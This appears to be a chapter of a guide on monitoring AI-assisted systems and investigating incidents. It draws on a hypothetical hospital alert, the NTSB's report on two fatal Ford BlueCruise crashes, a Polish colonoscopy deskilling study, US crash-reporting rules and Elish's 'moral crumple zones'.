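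The people who respond to a monitoring signal can fail, just as the software can. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots, warns that monitoring offers little protection if the signal comes too late or if operators lack the information, time or authority to respond. The clinical safety lead may be on leave when the chart's total reaches 10, or may have learned from false alarms to wait another month. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, recommends a committee that understands both the system and its clinical use, and that works through a checklist with the developer. A committee can cover for an absent member, but one that meets once a quarter may take longer to act than the chart took to signal.

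The hospital can test the whole chain, as it tested the alert. Once or twice a year, someone adds 20 made-up missed patients to the month's figures without telling the clinical safety lead, and records how many days pass before anybody asks about them.

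## Monitoring how operators use the system and keep their skills

The hospital's charts track the alert, but nurses' habits also change. A change in habits alone could cut the number of deteriorating patients found in a year from 920 to 580. A hospital that monitors only the software would not notice the drop until patients had been harmed.

Nurses may shorten their rounds, as predicted in the hazard analysis. They may also find workarounds. An unanswered alert goes to the nurse in charge after ten minutes, so a busy nurse might acknowledge every alert immediately and visit the patient later, or forget to. Other people may use the output for purposes nobody tested it for. For example, a doctor might send a patient home early because the software shows a low risk. Everyone also gets less practice at spotting deterioration unaided.

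### How ordinary work moves towards an accident

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) explains why he thought systems migrate towards higher risk. It describes work as taking place within three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money beyond the first, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers ask for efficiency to stay away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier ways to do the job to stay away from the second. Both pressures push work towards the third.

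People feel the cost and the workload every day, but they rarely notice the limit of safe operation until they cross it. Rasmussen thought layers of protection made this worse, because someone can drop one precaution without visible effect while the others still hold.

Experience can mislead a careful nurse. Of the hospital's 17,300 patients a year without an alert, 200 deteriorate, or about 1.2%. A nurse who skips a check on 50 of these patients has about a 55% chance ($0.988^{50}$) of seeing none of them deteriorate. Even when a patient does deteriorate, a colleague may notice in time, and the nurse who skipped the check may never hear about it.

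Rasmussen doubted that more rules or safety campaigns would keep work within safe limits for long, because the pressures on it never stop. He preferred to make the boundary of safe work visible and let people practise near it. His model has no units, so it cannot be used to measure how close a hospital is to that boundary. But it gives hospitals a reason to measure their precautions, such as the time between checks, without waiting for harm.

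Studies of drivers show a similar change. *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-week Field Trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) describes a trial in which 20 volunteers borrowed cars. Volunteers whose car could steer within its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Only ten people had that car, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

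### Deviations that become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process, in which an organisation approves each step. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on January 28, 1986. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed.

The design did not allow for hot gas damaging the O-rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They looked for the cause, calculated that the seal could withstand that much damage, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Later flights came back with more damage, and they analysed and accepted it in the same way. Each safe return seemed to support the previous decision. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying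 in such cold weather. Their data were weak by the standards everyone was used to, and their managers overruled them.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the managers mostly followed the rules, but that what counted as normal had shifted over several years. She rejected the popular account that they broke rules and knowingly risked lives. Her evidence is a detailed reconstruction of one disaster, so it shows that the process can happen but not how often it ends badly.

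The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose it tested the alert with blood results that arrived immediately. One night the results come two hours late and no patient is harmed, so a committee accepts two-hour delays. Later it accepts four-hour delays. Twenty such nights without harm are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with harm on as many as 14% of nights. The committee should therefore compare each request with the conditions in the original test, not with the last exception it granted. It should also give every exception an end date and extend it only after testing the alert with data that arrive equally late.

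Some deviations are improvements, such as when a ward checks its frailest patients every two hours, more often than the procedure requires. The hospital has to ask staff why they changed the work before it decides whether to stop the change, copy it or fix whatever made it necessary.

### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines what can happen when operator monitoring is too weak. The two crashes it covers each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on selected highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver still has to watch the road and take over when necessary. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the car warns the driver when it determines that they are distracted.

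On February 24, 2024, a driver in San Antonio, Texas, was following directions to a charging station when his car hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in his line of sight for about 12 seconds. He had owned his car since it was new and had driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

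On March 3, 2024, another driver, in a Ford, hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Hyundai's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota, and both drivers died. Investigators estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She was probably also using her phone.

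Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact. The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. The evidence of overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash, where the driver was sober and knew the system. In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk, and drunk drivers also hit stationary cars without automation. Investigators also could not interview her or find out how much experience she had with BlueCruise.

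Two crashes cannot show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. The NTSB cites a comparison of Nissan and BMW cars in which partial automation did not lower crash rates beyond what other safety features achieved. It also cites studies of several makes in which drivers did more things unrelated to driving while the automation was on.

### Comparing the rules for a distracted driver

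Ford's system gave its first warning when the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds without a break. A look at the road of only 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In the San Antonio driver's last five seconds, the camera recorded this sequence:

| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

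The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. Every look was long enough to reset the timer but too short for him to recognise a stationary car and react. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, sets stricter requirements for its top ratings. According to the NTSB's summary, the car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the ten-second count.

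The three-second limit would not have triggered a warning in the last five seconds, because his longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds. The ten-second limit might have, depending on what he did earlier. Ford's system had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for five or eight seconds (the records do not show which).

The NTSB adds these two looks to the final four seconds and gets a total of 14 to 20 seconds spent looking away from the road in the last 30 seconds before the crash. That total is higher than the evidence supports, because the look that led to the first warning began at least 34 seconds before the crash, so most of it falls outside the last 30. Counting only the time within those 30 seconds gives at least 10 seconds, or 13 if the second look lasted eight, plus any looks away that went unrecorded.

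The driver would therefore have reached the ten-second limit unless he reset the count by looking at the road for longer. The records do not show whether he looked at the road for two seconds in between, so there are three cases.

| Last two-second look at the road | When the recorded looks away reach ten seconds |
|---|---|
| Before the first long look away | 8 to 14 seconds before the crash |
| Between the two long looks away | 2.6 seconds before the crash if the second lasted eight seconds, and possibly never if it lasted five |
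| After the second warning | Never |

A warning 2.6 seconds before the crash would probably have come too late to prevent it. The car was about 285 feet from the Honda by then. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard.

With the three-second limit, both of his earlier warnings would have come at least two seconds sooner. But he got a warning eight seconds before the crash, when the Honda was already in view, and soon went back to the screen. It is more useful to make a driver look at the road long enough to understand what is there before the system treats him as attentive again. Similarly, a nurse can silence an alert within a second without having read it.

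### A phone in the line of sight

Neither time limit would have helped in the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash. The camera recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen the whole time, and the system classed her as attentive with high confidence. A picture from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

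Investigators tested this explanation in November 2024 in a parked car of the same model. They matched the driver's position, had a volunteer look at several marked points, and recorded how the system classified each look. When he looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, either upright or sideways, the system classified him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sat too low to see anything between the top of the wheel and the glass. The test used only one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver, but it showed that the fault exists.

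Euro NCAP also requires cars to detect phone use, including a phone held at 9 to 11 o'clock or 1 to 3 o'clock on the steering wheel. The Philadelphia driver's phone was probably close to 12 o'clock, so a car might pass in the listed positions and still miss hers. Testers need to try the positions drivers adopt once they learn what sets off a warning.

Drivers can learn to satisfy simpler monitors too. Older systems inferred attention from force on the steering wheel. In the 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in total. The NTSB credits Ford's camera with improving on such systems. But the camera tracks gaze, and a driver can look at the road without paying attention, just as staff can acknowledge an alert without visiting the patient.

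### Safety functions that did not work together

The driver was especially important in both crashes because the car's other protections were weak in the same situation. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for a vehicle its sensors had never detected moving. Ford told investigators that signs and bridges can look like stationary vehicles at long range, and that braking suddenly for no reason endangers traffic behind. It also said its handling of false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry.

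Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, worked at higher speeds but required high confidence that the obstacle was real. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. The owner's manual warned of weaker detection at night but did not explain that cruise control would not respond to a stationary vehicle above 65 mph.

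Ford has good reasons to avoid false braking, but doing so leaves the driver as the main protection against a rare event, and the car handles ordinary traffic well enough that watching the road seems unnecessary. The hospital has the same problem with the 200 patients its alert misses.

Ford also let drivers remove protections while BlueCruise was running. They could switch off emergency braking, although neither driver had. The function that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit was optional, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph more. In Philadelphia, that setting would have allowed 65 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The car was going faster, so investigators inferred that the function was off. At 45 mph, the driver would have had nearly eight seconds to see the stationary car instead of about five, and emergency braking would have been more likely to help.

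The NTSB recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding according to the road and the system's capabilities. It also asked for warnings about repeated brief glances away from the road, detection of objects in the driver's line of sight, and more timely warnings. These recommendations cover new vehicles, so following them would not by itself change cars already on the road.

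The equivalent for the hospital is to keep doing the four-hourly checks whenever the alert is running. A ward manager should not be able to use the alert as a reason to cancel them.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The colonoscopy study raises the possibility that people who use AI become worse at the task itself, as well as less attentive. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the live video from inside the bowel. Afterwards, doctors used the software for some procedures and not for others, depending on the date of the examination.

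The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI used | Procedures | Adenoma found | Rate |
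|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. Patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop bowel cancer later.

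Factors other than AI could explain the difference, although chance is unlikely to account for all of it. All the doctors worked at centres that introduced the software, so the study had no comparison group that never used it. The patients and the season also differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors could find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skills in three months.

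The detection rate in procedures that used AI supports the critics' case. It was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that doctors had previously achieved without AI. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of software raises detection, so something else may have lowered detection in both groups during the second period. But this evidence is weak, because a three-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance, and because lower skill, partly offset by the software, would produce the same pattern.

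The doctors each did only about 39 procedures with AI on average in those three months. That seems too few to make them forget what an adenoma looks like, but it could be enough to change how carefully they search. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the problem may appear sooner than a real loss of skill would, but also be easier to reverse.

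Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, one of the researchers, pointed out that the randomised trials may overstate the software's benefit. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the unassisted procedures used for comparison may be worse than normal practice was before AI. The hospital's limited release has the same weakness if nurses move between wards with and without the alert.

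A better study would randomly assign whole centres to introduce the software now or a year later, and measure unassisted detection in both groups throughout. It would also continue after doctors stopped using the software, to see whether their detection rate recovered. The Polish study is a good reason to measure unassisted detection, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much skill a hospital will lose.

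### What to log

In San Antonio, the camera's detailed record covered only the five seconds before the crash, so nobody can tell how long the driver had been looking back and forth. For comparison, investigators also need to know how many drivers look at the screen in the same way and arrive safely, which such a record doesn't show. The hospital should therefore log ordinary shifts as well as those on which something went wrong.

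| What to log | Possible sign of trouble | Other explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that nurses act on | A steady rise or fall | The vendor changed the threshold |
| Overrides, with a reason chosen from a short list | Nearly everyone picks the first reason | The first reason is usually right |
| Time from alert to acknowledgement, and from there to a review | Fast acknowledgements but slow reviews | A faulty record of when the nurse arrived |
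| Time between checks on patients without an alert | Longer gaps | Too few staff on the ward |
| Nurse's own judgement before she sees the software's | Growing agreement with the software, including its mistakes | The same readings mislead both |
| Results of practice without the alert | A lower detection rate | Harder practice cases |

The share of alerts that nurses act on doesn't by itself show whether they act on the right ones. Suppose two wards each get 100 alerts, of which 30 are correct, and the nurses on each ward act on 50. The nurses on the first ward act on 28 of the correct alerts, and those on the second act on only 15. Both wards have the same acceptance rate, but the first ignores alerts for two deteriorating patients and the second ignores alerts for 15. To detect this difference, the hospital has to link the alert log to what happened to the patients, which takes time and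 is harder when treatment prevents the outcome.

Late checks give a much faster signal. A ward with 28 patients and a check every four hours should complete 1,176 checks a week. Suppose 5% of them, or about 59, are normally late. With the same three-sigma limit as in the earlier charts, the ward's chart signals at 82 late checks. If nurses begin to neglect patients without an alert and the late share rises to 8%, the chart has about a 90% chance of signalling in the first week. Late checks tend to cluster on bad nights, so the real limit should be somewhat higher, but the hospital could still notice the change long before it had enough missed patients to count.

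The log should also record the conditions the nurse was working in, including the software version, any missing data, and the number of patients and staff. Ford's cars did not record whether the speed-limit function was on or which limit the car had detected, so investigators had to infer this from the car's speed. If the log does not show that blood results were missing, the hospital may blame nurses for distrusting alerts that they had good reason to distrust.

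New uses are harder to log because nobody planned for them. The hospital can look for people who open the software's risk score without having received an alert, then ask why they wanted it. If doctors use the score to decide who goes home, the hospital has to test it for that decision or stop the practice. A monthly conversation on the ward will reveal some workarounds that the software doesn't record, such as a paper list of patients whose alerts "don't count".

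### Practising without the system

Airlines have dealt with skills fading from lack of practice for longer than hospitals have. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions allow. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If nurses are similar, they will remember how to take a pulse but get worse at working out from several ordinary readings that a patient is in danger, so they need to practise that judgement.

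Nurses can get regular practice during the routine checks by recording their own judgement before they see the software's score. This is safer than turning the alert off for real patients, which would give realistic practice but take protection away from them.

The hospital can also test nurses on past cases. Suppose each of its 400 nurses judges four old records a month without seeing the alert, and one of the four is from a patient who deteriorated. At three minutes a record, this takes 12 minutes per nurse, or 80 hours a month across the hospital, and yields 400 judgements of deteriorating patients. If nurses recognise the deterioration in 60% of these, the true rate is probably within about five percentage points of that, though the margin is somewhat wider if many nurses see the same cases.

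One in four patients in the practice cases is deteriorating, compared with one in 20 on the wards, so nurses will probably search harder during practice than at work. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed 57% of these sudden, obvious hazards. Once or twice a year, the hospital should therefore give a smaller group of nurses a long set of records with few deteriorating patients, or include a deteriorating patient in a simulated shift. The practice results are still useful for tracking change, as long as the cases stay equally difficult.

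Nurses also need to learn the answers and see which early signs they missed, because only submitting judgements measures their skill but does little to maintain it. The monthly interval is a guess, since no study has established how often nurses need this kind of practice. The hospital can try longer intervals on some wards and keep them if the results do not get worse.

Nurses who joined after the alert was introduced may never have learned to find deteriorating patients without it, so a refresher would not be enough for them. The hospital could have new nurses complete their first weeks of training cases without the alert and compare their results with those of nurses who worked there before it was introduced.

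The results also affect when the hospital should switch the alert off. Its rule is to switch it off when missing data leave it flagging fewer patients than unaided staff find, as when it flagged 540 and they found 600. If unaided nurses now find only 500, switching it off could mean the hospital misses more patients. The hospital would need extra staff on the ward before it could safely switch off even a badly degraded alert.

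### Objections to monitoring staff

Nurses may reasonably object that logging their every response is a form of surveillance. Managers could use the log to punish slow workers or to find someone to blame after a death. Staff would then protect themselves by acknowledging alerts quickly and choosing the safest-looking reason for an override, which would make the log useless. Promising that the data are "for safety" will not resolve the objection if the manager who reads the log also writes the staff appraisals.

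Many US airlines collect routine flight data to find risky patterns, under programmes that the Federal Aviation Administration approves. The agency generally may not use these data to penalise pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines also agree with pilots' unions that only a few trusted people can link a flight to its crew. The hospital could likewise let one trusted person, whom the nurses' representatives accept, link a record to a name when a pattern needs explaining.

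Judging individuals from these data would also be unreliable. A nurse who does the monthly practice judges 12 deteriorating patients a year. If she finds seven, her true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 85%, so ranking nurses by these scores would mostly reflect chance. Each nurse can see her own results and ask for help, while managers see only totals for groups of at least ten.

Totals can hide one nurse who ignores every alert, and a colleague may be able to guess who was on duty even when a report omits names. The hospital still needs its usual procedures for dealing with dangerous practice, and staff should know in advance what evidence would trigger them. The agreement should also state who can read the log, how long the hospital keeps it and what it may not be used for.

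A system can often warn its operator without keeping a permanent record. A car can process camera images and alert a distracted driver without sending the images to anyone. According to the NTSB, Ford requires drivers to agree to data sharing when they first activate BlueCruise, but owners can later withdraw and keep using the system. Letting them withdraw protects their choice but may bias the data, because those who withdraw may drive differently from those who keep sharing. The hospital has the same trade-off if it lets nurses opt out. It could give them less reason to opt out by collecting less data, since it can measure late checks and slow reviews without filming anyone.

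## Finding out about incidents and investigating them

An organisation can investigate only the incidents it hears about, and staff often report an incident without mentioning the AI system. Suppose the hospital's software correctly alerts a nurse at 2:10 a.m. She acknowledges the alert within four seconds but doesn't reach the patient until 4:40, and the patient goes home weeks later with permanent kidney damage. The ward manager files an incident form under "delayed review". The form has no question about the alert, so the report never reaches the people responsible for the software.

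### Why organisations miss harm

Sometimes nobody recognises that AI contributed to an incident. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which republishes a Reuters investigation, describes at least 16 reports to the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. After reviewing the 16 cases, Medtronic concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the others on how the data appeared on screen and told the FDA that some came from "user confusion". That may be accurate, but a confusing screen can make a doctor miss an abnormal rhythm just as a faulty algorithm can.

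In other cases, the data are missing. After the San Antonio crash, the NTSB found that the car's BlueCruise module had stored nothing about it. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police photographs show its hazard lights flashing afterwards, and investigators never found out why the data were missing. One set of data that the car sent to Ford, a continuous record of BlueCruise's operation, stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In Philadelphia, the module saved only the last two seconds. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on in either car.

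A report can also go to someone who doesn't need its most important information. The car in Philadelphia called 911 automatically, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

The hospital can depend less on reports by searching its own records for patients who waited too long. Using both methods gives a rough estimate of how many incidents neither has found. Suppose that in one year staff report 40 incidents in which the alert contributed to a delay, a record search finds 60, and 24 appear in both. The search found 24 of the 40 reported incidents, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding unreported ones, the total is about 100. The two methods together found 76, so about 24 remain unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the most serious incidents.

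### The US crash-reporting order

In the United States, car makers must report certain crashes involving driving automation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order names the companies that must report and defines which crashes count. It covers self-driving cars and Level 2 systems such as BlueCruise, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. A crash can count if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash merely because the automation switched off just before impact.

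Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitor. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked for details. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford filed 35 reports on Level 2 crashes. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16, and the database does not show the source of another 11. Only two reports list data sent by the car as a source. One of those two crashes happened during a test of an experimental system, and the driver reported the other, according to its description. Ford's cars send the company data, but not whether the airbags went off.

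According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company's duty to report begins when it receives information about a crash from any source, even if the information is unverified. But the order does not require companies to build a way of finding out about crashes, so a manufacturer that hears of few crashes can comply fully and still file very few reports.

Tesla filed 2,439 reports over the same period, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers filed 99 and 60, and nine filed fewer than ten. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, and 83% of its reports came from those data. Without those reports, Tesla would still have filed about 415, nearly as many as all the other manufacturers combined. Automatic reporting explains much but not all of the gap. The rest could come from more cars, more miles with the automation on, or more crashes per mile, and the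 database does not show how much each contributes.

An invented comparison shows how far raw counts can mislead.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Reportable crashes | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share the maker learns of | 90% | 10% |
| Reports filed | 900 | 20 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |

Maker A files 45 times as many reports, though its cars crash half as often per mile. Dividing the reports by miles does not correct the ranking, because Maker B does not hear about most of its crashes. Even the last row would be a fair comparison only if both makers' customers drove on similar roads.

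NHTSA warns against such rankings in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, and one crash can appear in several reports. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the automation version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. An outsider would need all three to find out whether an update had caused a group of crashes.

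NHTSA has decided to keep the order in the form that took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a Level 2 crash within five days of hearing about it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. It no longer has to report a crash only because the car needed a tow. A fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 would therefore not prove there were fewer crashes. The NTSB's 2026 report still lists towing as a trigger, but NHTSA now applies it only to cars that drive themselves. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises NHTSA for narrowing the requirements when underreporting was the larger problem.

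The order's legal position is less settled than its content. Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information like this, and by law nobody has to answer a request that lacks it. The order last received approval in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA gave notice that it was applying to reinstate the approval for another three years and that it planned to turn the order into a regulation.

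In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of every reportable crash. It also wants the cars to record whether the automation was available and engaged, which warnings it gave and any faults. The NTSB first asked for similar recording in 2017, after the Williston crash. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider it, although the European Union already requires new cars to record what their accident-avoidance systems were doing. Automatic notification would make crash counts for new cars more complete, but ranking manufacturers would still require data on miles driven.

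### The TruDi reports

It is just as hard to tell from incident counts whether one product became more dangerous. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, about three years after it went on sale. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. The later reports describe at least ten injuries between late 2021 and November 2025, most of which allegedly involved the system showing surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and both claim that the AI contributed.

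Reports about TruDi rose from under three a year to about 25. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the number of operations is missing, just as the number of miles is missing for cars. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Doctors may also report more readily once they know a product contains AI, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of the same incident.

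Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits. Integra is right about what the reports can establish, and the FDA also cautions that they cannot be used alone to assign blame. But the reports also contain too little detail to rule out the device as a cause.

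To settle the question, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version used in each, and a record of where the system showed the instruments compared with where they really were. They would also need to know what the AI did. Acclarent says it identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the location of the instruments, which could be a separate function. The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, so investigators would have to separate the device's role from anything else the two operations had in common. The most useful comparison would be between surgeons using the old and new versions for the same kind of operation in the same months.

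### How to investigate

The hospital finds the patient with kidney damage through its record search. Its investigators first preserve the evidence, because much of it will soon disappear. They copy the alert's logs, the phone records and the staff rota, and ask the vendor to keep the exact version of the model and its threshold. They also save the data as the software received it. The patient's record may now show a blood result timed at 1 a.m. that reached the software an hour later, so rerunning the model on today's record could give a score that was not available that night.

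Next, they reconstruct what each person could see.

| Time | What happened | Nurse's phone | Nurse in charge's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | The software sends a correct alert | "Bed 14: at risk" | Nothing |
| 2:10 | The nurse, who is helping a patient who has fallen, acknowledges it | Alert disappears | "Bed 14: answered" |
| 2:40 | The 30-minute limit for a review passes | Nothing | "Bed 14: answered" |
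| 4:40 | The nurse finds the patient very ill on her next round | Nothing | "Bed 14: answered" |

Investigators need recorded data as well as people's memories. The Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph, but her car had recorded 72. But witnesses can report what machines miss. In San Antonio, another driver swerved around the stationary Honda and then saw the crash in her mirror, by her estimate 5 to 15 seconds later. Her account and the straight road helped the NTSB establish that no car ahead of the Ford had blocked its driver's view of the Honda and then moved aside.

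The investigators then ask why the nurse's action made sense to her. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that people rarely come to work to do a bad job, so an explanation that ends with "she should have gone" is unfinished. The ward's previous five alerts had all been false, which happens by chance about 17% of the time when 30% of alerts are right. A patient was on the floor in front of her. She thought pressing the button only stopped the ringing, but it also kept the alert from passing to the nurse in charge after ten minutes. The investigators can describe the same situation to ten other nurses without revealing how it ended. If seven of them would have done the same, retraining this nurse will not prevent the next case.

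The fourth step is to trace the controls that should have caught the delay. Leveson, who developed STPA, has a companion method for accidents called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). Investigators work through the control structure and establish what each controller was responsible for, what it did and what information it lacked. The vendor had designed the button to close the alert. The hospital had tested what happens when an alert goes unanswered because the nurse has gone home, but not what happens when a nurse answers an alert and then cannot act on it. Managers received the average time to acknowledgement, which looked excellent because nurses pressed the button at once.

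Investigators should also record what they ruled out and why. The NTSB ruled out the weather, the road and mechanical defects as causes of both crashes, so later readers don't need to reopen those questions. It sent recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation because each controlled something that could have made the crashes less likely.

Finally, they look for the same conditions elsewhere. Suppose they search the year's 2,700 alerts and find 900 that nurses acknowledged within ten seconds. The nurse reviewed the patient within 30 minutes in 810 of those cases, but not in the other 90. If about 30% of those 90 alerts were right, which is the usual rate, about 27 deteriorating patients waited too long, and the hospital had investigated only one of those cases. A rule against quick acknowledgement would be a poor remedy, because it would mostly affect nurses who then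 reviewed the patient on time.

### Who takes the blame

If the hospital had stopped at the first line of its incident form, it would have blamed the nurse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, Elish argues, the nearest person, who had little control over what the system did, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

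Her cases include Three Mile Island, where a light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because the light was off, and much of the early blame fell on them. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft.

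The legal outcome of the Uber crash in Tempe also fits Elish's account. The NTSB criticised both the company and the test driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

There is still a serious case for holding operators responsible. Uber employed the test driver to watch the road, and she was looking at her phone. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and driving 27 mph over the limit, and no design of BlueCruise would excuse that. If operators expect an investigation to blame "the system" whatever they do, some may take less care. Patients can also reasonably expect an answer from the person who treated them, and a finding that spreads responsibility across a hospital can leave nobody accountable. Elish's evidence is also limited, because a few well-chosen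 cases show that people misplace blame but not how often.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. The Philadelphia driver can be fully to blame for driving drunk, and Ford can still be at fault for a camera that mistakes looking at a phone for looking at the road, since the same flaw could endanger a sober driver. The fair test for blaming an individual is whether they knew about the danger, had the time and means to act, and did something that most colleagues in the same position would not have done. By this test the drunk driver is to blame, but the nurse is not, because she didn't know what the button did and most of her colleagues would have pressed it. The captain of the Gettysburg is a harder case, since investigators found that he had enough information to hold fire but also that faults in his strike group had gone uncorrected for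 weeks.

Blame can also ruin the search for causes, because people who fear punishment say less. US law deals with this partly by keeping the two separate. The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but does not decide who is liable, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. The hospital can similarly give any disciplinary case to people who did not take part in the safety investigation and cannot use its interviews.

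### Near misses

Most of the hospital's 90 late reviews did no lasting harm. Such near misses are valuable because they are far more common than disasters and the people involved can usually describe what happened. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning, which might have prevented the crash, did not reach TWA's. People in aviation learned the value of near misses from this crash.

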